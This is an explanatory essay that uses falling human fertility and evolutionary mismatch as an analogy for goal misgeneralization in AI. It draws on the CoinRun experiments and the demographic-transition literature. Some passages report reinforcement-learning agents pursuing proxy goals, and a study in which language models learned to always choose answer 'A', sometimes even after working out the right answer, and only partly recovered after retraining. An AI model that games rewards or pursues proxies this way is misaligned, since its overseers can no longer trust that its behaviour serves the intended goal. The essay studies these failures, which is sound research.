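# Can Cultural and Institutional Pressure Correct Misgeneralized Human Drives?

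## What does it mean for a human drive to misgeneralize?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, something that once led to a certain outcome but no longer does. Machine learning researchers coined the term for computer agents, but humans may be an older example. Natural selection left people with drives for sex, food, status and the care of infants, and for most of human history people who acted on those drives had surviving descendants. In modern conditions, people still act on these drives but have few children.

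Genes change too slowly to close that gap within a few generations, but culture and institutions work faster. Governments pay parents, some religious communities honour large families, and some states have restricted contraception and abortion. These pressures act on people whose drives selection had already shaped, much as AI developers use later rounds of training to correct a model that earlier rounds produced. Whether such pressure can bring the old outcome back depends partly on what went wrong.

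### Selection as an optimizer

Natural selection "tries" to achieve something only in a technical sense. Organisms reproduce, their offspring inherit their design, and random mutations alter it. Variants that cause their carriers to leave more offspring become more common, and those that cause them to leave fewer tend to die out. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, compare the accumulated result to the work of an engineer without foresight.

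Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, gives the process in one line of population genetics:

$$\Delta_{NS}E(g) = \mathrm{cov}(w, g)$$

Here $g$ is the heritable part of some trait, and $w$ is an individual's relative fitness, which is its descendants' share of the next generation divided by its own share of the present one. The left-hand side is the change in the population's average $g$ due to selection. If people with a stronger heritable taste for sugar leave more descendants than others, the covariance is positive and the taste spreads. No term in the equation represents an aim. Gardner still defends talk of purpose, because selection always pushes towards higher individual fitness and organisms therefore come to look designed to maximize it. A design can also fail at its purpose, as a broken watch does.

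Fitness here means inclusive fitness, an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) explains how to calculate it. A trait changes the number of offspring its carrier has, and it may also change the number that other individuals have. Biologists multiply the second change by relatedness, $r$, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins. Selection favours a helpful trait when the number of offspring the carrier loses, $c$, is smaller than $br$, the number the relative gains times relatedness. A woman who gives up one child of her own so that her sister can raise three more loses 1 and gains 1.5, so one childless aunt doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. A whole population with few births is harder to explain this way, because the sisters have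 few children too.

In humans, the first optimizer is natural selection, the process that shaped the drives. Its target, the outcome it selects for, is inclusive fitness, although the essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes that description. In an AI model, the first optimizer is the model's earlier training.

### Drives as proxies

A process can select for one thing and produce something that pursues another. The standard statement of this point in AI safety is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which separates what a system is for from what it pursues, if anything. A bottle cap is for keeping water in, but it pursues nothing, because its designer did all the searching. A brain, by contrast, can search through plans by its own standards, and those standards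 need only have worked well enough in the past. Hubinger and colleagues offer the decision not to have children as a possible example of this mismatch. They also warn that they do not expect the analogy with evolution to survive intense scrutiny, and use it mainly to explain their concepts.

Tooby and Cosmides had reached a similar view from biology. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* calls organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. Selection built certain mechanisms over evolutionary time, and those mechanisms, not selection, govern what a person does today. When a mechanism is directed at a goal, the goal is immediate, such as staying warm or protecting one's infant. Their earlier paper, *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), adds that selection fixed an organism's genes before the organism met the conditions of its own life. Its behaviour will therefore suit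 those conditions only to the extent that they resemble past ones.

A near goal of this kind is a proxy, something a system pursues because it accompanied the target in the conditions that shaped the system. The human preference for sweetness is a clear example. The review *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes this preference as a rule, roughly "if food tastes sweet, eat it now". The rule was useful when food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit. Cheap confectionery triggers the same rule with different results. The LessWrong forum's entry on *adaptation executors* points out that people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients do not start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, as they would if taste tracked fitness.

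*What Makes It Difficult to Start an Intimate Relationship* describes sexual desire and romantic love as adaptations that motivate people to put energy into finding mates. Neither has to involve wanting a child. With reliable contraception, a person can satisfy both for decades and have no children, so success at mating no longer implies success at reproduction. But sex alone was never enough to reproduce successfully. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* lists separate desires to have sex, to have children and to look after children, and few infants would have survived without the desire to look after them.

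The drive to care for infants is more closely tied to passing on genes than sexual desire is, since a child who dies passes on none. It is still a proxy, because people also feel protective towards children who are not their own. The drive acts mostly after a birth, and a single child, even an adopted one, can engage it fully. People can therefore have a strong drive to care for children and still have very few.

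Status fits the pattern less well. Respected members of small groups plausibly got more food, allies and mates, and had more surviving children. Much modern status comes from long education and demanding careers, which take up years when people might otherwise raise a family. Whether this trade-off explains low birth rates is an empirical question.

Biologists call this general condition evolutionary mismatch. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* defines it as a change in the environment that leaves a trait unable, or less able, to produce the effect it was selected for. There are many examples in other animals. *The evolution of personality disorders* mentions seabirds that choose floating plastic over fish, and insects that lay their eggs on asphalt instead of on a pond. Mismatch is broader than misgeneralization because it includes traits that simply stop working, as well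 as cases where the organism still acts skilfully but towards the wrong thing.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard demonstration. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and only reaching the coin earned reward. Each level had a different layout, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin on the way.

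Agents of this kind still pick up some coins after the move, which can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that the agent's reward hardly changed, because the agent was running into coins by accident. An outcome can therefore keep occurring fairly often when nothing in the system is directed at it any longer.

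Langosco and colleagues first called this an "objective robustness failure", then adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. They define it as occurring when an agent trained on an intended reward $R$ earns little of $R$ in new conditions but still acts capably, as if it were maximizing some other reward $R'$. To make "as if" precise, they ask whether the agent's path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of mechanical policies without goals. In a small grid world, this comparison gave a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and gave 0.067 to a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

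Shah and colleagues drop the requirement of reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. They do not require an inner desire, only behaviour that fits some other goal and not the intended one. When the idea is applied to people, the ability condition excludes couples who cannot conceive but includes people who could have more children and skilfully pursue other things.

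Misgeneralization also differs from giving a system the wrong objective, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls misspecification. The paper notes that the reward in the coin case was correct, because the agent received it if and only if it took the coin. The problem was that "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward on every training level.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a system may learn a proxy because proxies are often simpler to learn than the real objective and bring rewards more often along the way. They cite food and love as human examples. Eating is rewarding at once, while the number of a person's descendants becomes known generations too late to guide anyone's behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a proxy can also survive training if distinguishing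 situations, where pursuing it can do badly by the true goal, are rare enough. If their share of training is no larger than the margin of error that training tolerates, a policy that always follows the proxy can still count as near-optimal. The human parallel likewise assumes that our ancestors seldom faced situations in which following their drives meant leaving fewer descendants.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is a closer match for the pursuit of status or money than the coin experiment is. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

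The coin problem is easy to fix during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. The equivalent fix for humans would be to rerun evolution with contraception present in some ancestral environments. Since that is impossible, any correction has to work on people as they already are.

### Counting births

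Judging whether a correction has worked requires three demographic terms. The total fertility rate, or TFR, is the number of children a woman would have if she experienced a single year's birth rates at every age. It is available quickly, but it describes a hypothetical woman. Completed cohort fertility is the average number of children born to women of one birth cohort by the end of their childbearing years. It is reliable but takes decades to measure. Replacement level is the fertility that keeps a population constant without migration, about 2.1 children per woman where mortality is low.

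The two measures of fertility can differ because of the tempo effect, a change in the TFR caused by women having children earlier or later rather than having more or fewer. If every woman who was going to give birth next year waited one more year, next year's TFR would drop to zero, even if none of them ended up with fewer children. Conversely, a policy that only leads women to have children sooner raises the TFR temporarily. Demographers have a formula that adjusts for such shifts.

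Births are also only a rough measure of inclusive fitness. Selection acts on differences between individuals. Gardner gives an example in which it favours the most selfish individuals, even though the spread of selfishness lowers average fitness. Low average fertility therefore does not mean that selection has stopped.

### The second layer and four tests

A second layer is a later process, such as culture, law or further training, that acts on a system the first optimizer has already shaped. Examples include a child allowance and a sermon on the duties of parents. The layer has no built-in tendency to repair anything. Human culture also produced contraception and long education, and *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* notes more generally that evolved psychology helped to create the novel environments that now fit it badly. In humans, the first optimizer, natural selection, continues to act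 slowly alongside the second layer, whereas the earlier training of an AI model is normally over before the later training begins.

Four tests separate the ways in which such a layer can succeed or fail.

*Level* is whether the outcome returns to its former or intended value. A policy that raises fertility from 1.3 to 1.5 children per woman has an effect but does not restore replacement fertility. The benchmark has to be explicit, and cohort fertility is safer evidence than period fertility.

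Cultural and institutional pressure may change what people want, or only what they do. A cash payment may let a couple have a child they already wanted, while a norm learned in childhood may change how many they want. Similarly, an agent that reaches the coin because walls block every other route has not acquired the goal of collecting coins. Behaviour in familiar conditions is weak evidence of motive. When Langosco and colleagues let their agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there, even though the part of the network that estimates future reward assigned the highest value to standing next to the wall. While the wall was solid, the goals of going right and going to the wall had produced the same behaviour.

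*Persistence* is whether the effect lasts after the pressure stops. Changed motives make this more likely but don't guarantee it, because each generation has to learn its norms for itself. Behaviour can also outlast the pressure through habit alone.

The institutions that put pressure on human drives have their own aims, which differ from natural selection's target of spreading genes. A government may want future taxpayers and soldiers, and a church may want members. These aims may favour births for a time, but a state that can fill its workforce through immigration has less need of them. Institutional pressure can then diverge from natural selection's target, just as the drives did.

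A language-model version of the coin experiment shows how a correction can work in one setting and fail in another. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right answer was always option A. Many of the models then chose A regardless of where the right answer was, in some cases after working out the correct number in their written reasoning. The researchers then trained the models for 200 steps on shuffled answers, a small-scale version of a second layer. Some models recovered on mathematics, but recovery on other subjects was only partial. Two of the three runs of one small model still picked A about 84% of the time on a 50-question test of those subjects.

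## Does low fertility show that evolution's target was lost?

Writers on AI safety call a system "aligned" when its goals match those of the people or process that shaped it. They disagree about whether the gap between human drives and genetic fitness shows that evolution failed to align humans. Some cite contraception as evidence that it failed, while others cite the world's population of eight billion as evidence that it succeeded.

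Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things, namely motives, population size and current fertility. Very few people are trying to spread their genes. The human population is huge, but its size reflects growth over past generations. Fertility is now below replacement level in much of the world. These facts are compatible, but only current fertility bears directly on whether the old drives still produce descendants.

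### What individuals want

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues from people's motives that they don't maximize genetic fitness. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that did the same job better, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food. They would also make you just attractive enough to offset any lost appeal to mates. Soares would refuse, though someone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept. He also asks parents whether their children would lose almost all their value if they moved to silicon bodies and no longer had genomes. If not, the parents care about their children rather than the children's genes.

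Soares grants that no small change to human psychology would greatly raise fitness, because selection would probably have found it already. He still thinks a person is plainly different from something that maximizes fitness. In an earlier essay, he used condoms to argue that people did not start eating and having sex for the sake of genetic fitness, even once they could reason about it. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* quotes a passage from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* in which his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that farming did not immediately separate human behaviour from fitness. That happened later, he says, when contraception and much other technology arrived in a burst too fast for selection to follow.

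Answers to imaginary offers are weak evidence, but sperm donation is a similar offer that is real. A donor can have far more children than a man who raises his own, with almost no effort or expense. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children, and thinks no other reproductive strategy comes close. Yet few men are interested, as a critic who writes as TekhneMakre argues in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. Jacob Cannell, the other participant, replies that some men donate for little or no pay, and that a few have committed serious crimes to father more children. TekhneMakre accepts that such men probably do pursue genetic fitness, as do women who freely choose to have a dozen children. But there are so few of them that Soares's claim holds for people in general.

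Eli Tyre saw the human drive for social status as a reason to doubt that evolution had failed at alignment. In his post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, he observes that people plan for decades, in careers none of their ancestors could have imagined, to become prestigious by local standards. People recognize and work towards the local standard whether it is money, technical skill or military success.

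He later called the post badly written and made a narrower claim. He now says that evolution gave humans at least one abstract goal that they pursue with their full intelligence, though it did not align them to inclusive fitness. Tyre had previously believed evolution could only instil tastes for things close to the senses, such as sugar. Male sexual preference does seem to work that way, since learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive. But Tyre could not list sights and sounds that would cover everything people do for prestige.

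Steven Byrnes, who writes about the neuroscience of social instincts, replied under Tyre's post that a simpler mechanism may be enough. People may find it rewarding when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good about them, and learning can extend this to strangers on an internet forum. He thinks this mechanism works for certain social goals but could not work for inclusive fitness. Another commenter objected that nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it.

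Even if Tyre is right about status, his example fits goal misgeneralization well, because people pursue this proxy capably whether or not it still leads to children.

### Was fitness ever the target?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala doubts that there was a single target to lose. His conclusion, in the words of the alternative title quoted above, is that evolution suggests "robust rather than fragile generalization". One of his examples is the peppered moth. Most English peppered moths were light until industrial soot made dark ones harder for birds to see. Dark moths then became common, and light ones returned when the air cleared. Sotala concludes that selection favours particular traits, and that the favoured traits change with the environment.

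He supports this with a calculation about a breeder who likes light moths. A single gene has a light version and a dark version, and the breeder starts with 100 moths that carry 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. All the moths with two light copies may breed, as may 75% of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies. If each chosen moth contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm), the next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of each version is its number of new copies divided by its number of old ones:

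$$w_{light} = \frac{5400}{120} = 45, \qquad w_{dark} = \frac{2600}{80} = 32.5$$

Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the two numbers measure how strongly the breeding favoured them. The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the choosing. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013), a philosophy of biology paper, reaches a similar view by examining four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness. It argues that under each definition, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, and the basic theory of evolution can be stated without the concept of fitness.

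On this account, selection favoured humans with a mixture of desires and a way of weighing them against each other. People have always limited their families when children were a burden. Sotala quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children could soon work, wanted larger families. Sotala takes up the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern people to the habits of foragers. If so, people still weigh their desires as they evolved to, and doing so now leads them to have small families. Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which 78% of those polled either had children or wanted them.

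An AI researcher who comments as leogao agreed with most of these facts but thought they did not refute the argument. In nature, dark moths spread because they survived and reproduced better in sooty places, whereas the breeder chose a colour first and then bred moths of that colour. So it is reasonable to say that survival and reproduction are closer to what nature selects for than any colour is. The equation in the previous section supports leogao here, because relative fitness $w$ is in every calculation, whatever the trait $g$ is.

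The evidence on infanticide also shows less than it might seem to, because foraging parents who could not carry two infants may have raised more surviving children by abandoning one. Most modern parents who stop at one child face no such limit. Leogao's main point is that misgeneralization doesn't require new desires, because the old ones can persist while their consequences change.

Sotala replied by separating two versions of the argument from evolution. In the weak version, training a system to pursue a goal in one setting doesn't ensure that its behaviour will serve that goal in another. Sotala accepts this. In the strong version, humans now behave in ways completely disconnected from what evolution selected for, so we should expect an AI's behaviour to diverge almost unrecognizably from its intended goal. He rejects this because most people still want children and work hard to raise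 them. Low fertility supports the weak version but doesn't establish the strong one. Whether either version applies to AI is also disputed. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training because what animals learn in their lifetimes is lost when they die.

### Scoring the sub-goals

Dynomight considers two possible explanations for the failure. Evolution might have broken reproductive fitness into the wrong sub-goals, or the sub-goals might have been good ones that it failed to make people care about. The blogger admits that evolution never optimized for sub-goals directly. But if people still pursue one strongly, that is some evidence that people can be aligned to it. Dynomight takes seven sub-goals from a 2010 psychological model and scores how strongly modern people pursue each, with 10 meaning as strongly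 as in our evolutionary past.

| Sub-goal | Score | Dynomight's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical needs | 9.5 | People still avoid hunger and cold, but many eat badly |
| Self-protection | 9 | People avoid violence and drowning, but handle uncertain risks poorly |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could have more friends with moderate effort |
| Status | 10 | Interest has not fallen and may have risen |
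| Finding mates | 8 | Substitutes and other activities compete with it |
| Keeping mates | 8 | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but the ancestral rate is uncertain |
| Parenting | 7 | Some people go to great lengths to have children, but fertility is falling |

The average is about 8.2. Dynomight says the numbers are made up and expects other people's to differ. They are best read as one person's impressions, especially since nobody can measure how much our ancestors cared about friendship. The average also gives parenting the same weight as keeping warm, although parenting has much more to do with the number of births.

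Dynomight concludes that the failure was mainly in the breakdown of evolution's target into sub-goals. The main evidence is sperm donation, which would spread a man's genes widely but serves none of the seven sub-goals in the table, so a man can score 10 on all of them and never consider it. The blogger also gives the opposing view, that donation is an unusual case and that birth rates are falling mostly because people don't care enough about parenting. The opposing view better explains low fertility in whole populations. Women can't have hundreds of children, and a country doesn't need mass sperm donation to reach 2.1 children per woman. Most couples who have one child could have a second by ordinary means.

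Dynomight also credits culture for much of current fertility. Many people grew up with parents who taught them to value having children, and birth rates would probably be lower without that teaching. If so, current fertility already includes the effect of a second layer. Dynomight is less hopeful about cultural evolution among AI systems, which might spread messages in favour of copying themselves.

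### Eight billion people

Cannell prefers to judge the result by the size of the human population. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he scores a typical great ape species at 1 and estimates that humans score more than 10,000. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities increase suddenly and its good behavior fails to keep up. Cannell argues that humans have already been through such a jump in ability, and that their population grew enormously. He adds that if intelligence tended to disconnect a species' behavior from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had stopped reproducing, but he knows of none.

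He also doesn't think that individuals who have no children show that evolution's target was lost. In many species only a small fraction of individuals ever reproduce, and selection depends on differences in reproduction. He judges by whether the world that human brains have made contains many copies of human genes, and it does.

TekhneMakre replied that selection doesn't favour large populations as such. As in Gardner's example of selfishness, a gene that helps its carriers at the expense of the species will spread until everyone has it, even if the species then dies out. A gene that helps the species at its carriers' expense will disappear, even if it would have made the population larger. Selection within a species therefore raises a gene's share of the population, whatever happens to the total. Cannell answered that, by this standard, a gene that cut a population from a million to ten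 would be a perfect success if all ten survivors carried it. He added that selection between larger groups works against such genes. TekhneMakre thinks selection between groups is much too weak to explain how humans came to be as they are.

TekhneMakre and Cannell each changed their positions slightly in their later dialogue. TekhneMakre stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no preferences about the long-run future for humans to be misaligned with. He proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for an agent that was selected for one thing but pursues another. Cannell accepted that people vary greatly in how far they pursue their own genetic fitness, and that his comparison would not hold if a single AI suddenly took over the world.

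Cannell is right that the human population is a remarkable biological success. But a population can stay large for decades after its fertility falls below replacement, so we can't tell from its size whether people's present motives would be enough to maintain it. TekhneMakre suggested this by calling the success temporary. Cannell objected that this assumes a future decline, and a commenter under his essay put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, still above replacement. Neither the total population nor the world average shows whether people in low-fertility countries are leaving fewer descendants than they could.

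### Do smaller families leave more descendants?

Low fertility might still serve evolution's target if having fewer children led to more descendants in later generations. Parents with two children can give more time and money to each child than parents with six. If that helped the two have more surviving children and grandchildren in total than the six, selection would favour the small family. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring, where "quality" includes a child's chances of reproducing.

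Such trade-offs exist. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence of one among eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finns, using parish registers that covered three generations. The review *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why modern conditions might strengthen the trade-off. Children no longer help produce food or income, and skilled jobs require long and expensive education. Many evolutionary demographers have therefore argued that small modern families may be adaptive if the economic rewards are large enough.

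According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, many early studies asked whether low fertility could pay off in the long run without looking at what people actually did. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan explained low fertility differently. He argued that selection gave people a desire for wealth and status and a tendency to balance family size against them, because wealth and status used to help children survive and reproduce. In modern economies, parents can keep investing in their children's success long after more investment has stopped adding descendants. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) traces this psychology to a way of life in which getting food required skills that took years to learn.

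Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the two explanations against each other. Of 14,192 babies born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, they studied the 13,672 who remained after losses and exclusions. They had records of these people's parents and used national registers to trace the cohort's biological descendants to the end of 2009. The parents had 3.2 children on average and the cohort members 1.7. They compared school marks, university entry, income, survival to 16, marriage before 40 and number of children, adjusting for differences such as birthweight and the mother's age.

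Small families did bring social advantages. Cohort members from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than those from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university. The advantage persisted among the cohort's grandchildren but was much weaker. Parental family size explained an extra 2.0% of the variation in education among cohort members and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

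Small families didn't bring more descendants. Coming from one gave later generations no advantage in survival, marriage or number of children. To combine the generations into one measure, Goodman and colleagues estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness as

$$F = \sum_i r_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the number of further children that descendant $i$ could expect, given their age, sex and existing children, and $r_i$ is that descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, which halves with each generation. If small families were the better long-term strategy, $F$ would peak at some moderate number of children. It rose in a nearly straight line instead, across the full range of family sizes and for people from both richer and poorer backgrounds. The number of children that would have maximized it was far above the average of 1.7.

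A person's number of children correlated at 0.84 with their estimated long-term fitness. Some of this correlation is built in because people with more children start with more descendants to count. More importantly, the descendants of large families had no reproductive disadvantage that cancelled out this head start. Bolund (2017) notes that the Swedish result supports using lifetime reproductive success to estimate selection in modern populations, though findings elsewhere conflict with it.

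An earlier American study points the same way. In 1995, Kaplan, Lancaster, Bock and Johnson published an analysis of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, whom they had recruited at service stations. Goodman and colleagues list it among several studies in which children from smaller families were better educated or richer, but were no more likely to survive and had no more children of their own. The sample was less representative than the Swedish one and followed only the men's children. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan and his colleagues later tested his wider theory with data from Albuquerque and a national survey. They say that the results support the theory but are not definitive, partly because some of the analyses came before the hypotheses.

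The Swedish study covers only one generation from one part of a country with an unusually strong welfare state, and it has no genetic data. Its estimate of future births assumes that 2009 birth rates continue. It also counts only direct descendants, so it leaves out any help that childless people gave to their relatives' children. The period was peaceful and increasingly prosperous, so the data can't show whether inherited wealth would save some families in a famine or a war. Still, a defender of the adaptive view would need to find a benefit large enough to outweigh several generations of fewer descendants.

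*Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations* (Stulp and Barrett, 2015) reviews a long debate in which critics have used the lack of a link between wealth and fertility to question evolutionary accounts of human behaviour. In the Uppsala data, cohort members from higher-status homes had more children, mainly because men from low-status homes were more often childless, but this advantage had disappeared by the next generation. Comparing the fertility of rich and poor people doesn't show whether either group would leave more descendants by having larger families, though in the Uppsala data both would have.

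The social benefit of a small family was also greatest for people who already had high status. These parents could best afford more children, but each extra child reduced the others' education more than in lower-status families. Pressure to have larger families therefore has to overcome a tradeoff between how many children parents have and how well those children do by the standards their parents care about.

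## How did births come apart from the drives that used to produce them?

Family size fell during the demographic transition, a change from high death and birth rates to low ones. The transition began in Europe around 1800 and has since reached almost every country. Death rates usually fall first and birth rates follow decades later, so the population grows quickly in between. In most countries outside Africa, birth rates then fell below replacement level.

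### Deaths fell, then births

*Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition* (Vogl 2026) uses Sweden, which has the world's oldest national system of birth and death statistics, to show the usual order, in which mortality falls before fertility. In 1800, 270 of every 1,000 Swedish babies died before their first birthday. By 1900 the figure was 107, and by 2000 it was 3. Life expectancy began to rise early in the nineteenth century, but the total fertility rate stayed at around 4.5 children per woman until a sustained decline began in 1880. It fell by 1.7 children between 1900 and 1950, and by another 0.7 by 2000.

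The high birth rates of the past produced fewer surviving descendants than they might suggest. Without migration, a population holds steady in the long run when the average woman has one daughter who lives long enough to become a mother:

$$\pi \times \ell \times \mathrm{TFR} = 1$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of babies who are girls, and $\ell$ is the share of girls who survive to the average age of motherhood. If 49% of babies are girls and 98% of them survive, replacement level is about 2.1. If only 60% survive, it is 3.4. When mortality falls, parents can have fewer births and still leave as many surviving children. Vogl calculates that by 1917 Swedish fertility had fallen just enough to cancel the extra growth that longer lives had caused, so the decline up to then had not left Swedes with fewer descendants than their ancestors before 1800 had.

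In *Demographic Transitions*, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) date these changes by fitting straight lines to each country's birth and death rates. In Great Britain, the death rate began to fall in 1793 and the birth rate in 1884. The birth rate then fell by about 0.36 births per thousand people each year until 1939, or about 20 in total.

France was an exception. Its births began to fall in the late eighteenth century, first around Paris, many decades before its deaths did. Lyman Stone, in a 2019 essay for Public Discourse, describes a study of the village of Saint-Germain-d'Anxure, where fertility fell by one child per woman between 1787 and 1815, although child mortality had not yet fallen much and literacy had not risen. Vogl cites research that links the early French decline to secularization and to inheritance reforms after the Revolution that gave parents a reason to have fewer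 heirs. France's TFR was close to replacement in 2010, at 2.017, but had fallen to 1.639 by 2023.

Births have fallen faster in countries where the decline started later. Among completed transitions, those that began before 1870 took more than 150 years on average, and those that began between 1960 and 1990 took about 35. These averages leave out declines still under way, but Fernández-Villaverde and Guner find that recent declines are still steeper when those are included.

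The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put world fertility at 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Replacement level for the whole world is closer to 2.2 than 2.1, because more girls die young in poor countries. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that world fertility is probably already below replacement, for the first time in history. The UN's central projection is that this will happen in about two decades. But *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected. The world average is therefore no longer good evidence that fertility remains above replacement, though a commenter on Cannell's essay used it that way.

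Fertility also varies widely around the average. It is about 4.3 in sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.87 in Singapore in 2025, and in South Korea it has risen from 0.72 in 2023 to around 0.8. Population responds slowly to low fertility. China's fertility fell below 2.1 more than three decades ago, but deaths began to outnumber births there only in the last few years.

### Before the pill

Vogl notes that most of the historical decline in births in the West came before effective modern contraceptives were widely used. Britain's long fall in births had ended two decades before the contraceptive pill went on sale around 1960.

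Late marriage had kept births down long before that. Since the Middle Ages, many western Europeans had married late or not at all, so Sweden started its transition at 4.5 children per woman, while most non-European populations started at 6 or more. But late marriage explains the low starting point better than it explains the decline, which took place within marriage. Married couples needed no new invention to limit births, since they could practise withdrawal, abstain from sex or resort to abortion.

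Between 1900 and 1950, Swedish couples were apparently starting families and then stopping. Birth rates fell by more than 77% among women in their forties and by more than 45% among women in their thirties, while teenagers had more births than before. After 1950, the main change was among women under 23, whose birth rate fell by more than 65% as they put off having children.

A British court case is more evidence that the decline didn't depend on better methods. In 1877 Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant published a banned book on birth control and went on trial for it. Stone reports that British fertility started to fall within a year (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner's fitted line puts the start slightly later, in 1884). The economists Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon found that fertility fell earliest and most steeply in districts where newspapers covered the trial most. But the newspapers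 almost never described any methods, and the main methods in the book had little scientific basis. The change was that people could now talk openly about limiting their families.

Modern experiments also suggest that contraceptives alone don't determine how many children people have, because they only make a small family easier for people who want one. In rural Burkina Faso, where women had about five children each, researchers gave some women free access to contraception and found no effect on births. Broader family planning programmes, which may include information and counselling, moderately reduced births in trials in Bangladesh, Ghana and Malawi.

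### Economic explanations

Parents may want fewer births when more of their children survive. Those who expect some of their children to die may have extra ones as insurance, or may have another child after a death. A mother whose baby dies also stops breastfeeding, which makes her fertile again sooner. Communities may encourage births to make up for deaths in general. Vogl finds good evidence that parents and communities replace lost children, but little that parents have extra children in advance. When the smallpox vaccine reached Sweden, for example, women had fewer births but no fewer surviving children. Lower mortality can therefore explain why families went from six births to four, if two of the six used to die, but not why parents with two healthy children stop there.

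Another explanation is that parents trade off the number of children they have against how much they invest in each. The economic version of this theory can hold even if small families don't leave more descendants, and the Uppsala study found that they don't. If parents spend $q$ on each of $n$ children, they spend $nq$ in total, and one more child costs them $q$. If they spend twice as much on each child because skilled jobs demand more schooling, having another child also costs twice as much.

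*Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space* (2024) builds this choice into a model in which new production and medical technology spreads outwards from Britain. The model reproduces the timing and increasing speed of transitions around the world. It also reproduces the tendency for schooling to rise fastest where fertility falls fastest. The trade-off could therefore have produced the pattern, though other causes might have too.

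The third main explanation is the value of women's time. Time spent on a child is often time not spent earning, so higher wages for women make each child more costly. Vogl's review shows this effect with a case in each direction. In historical Sweden, women did much of the dairy work. When the international price of butter rose, their wages rose and fertility fell. In Brazil, genetically engineered soy raised incomes but reduced the work available to women, and fertility rose.

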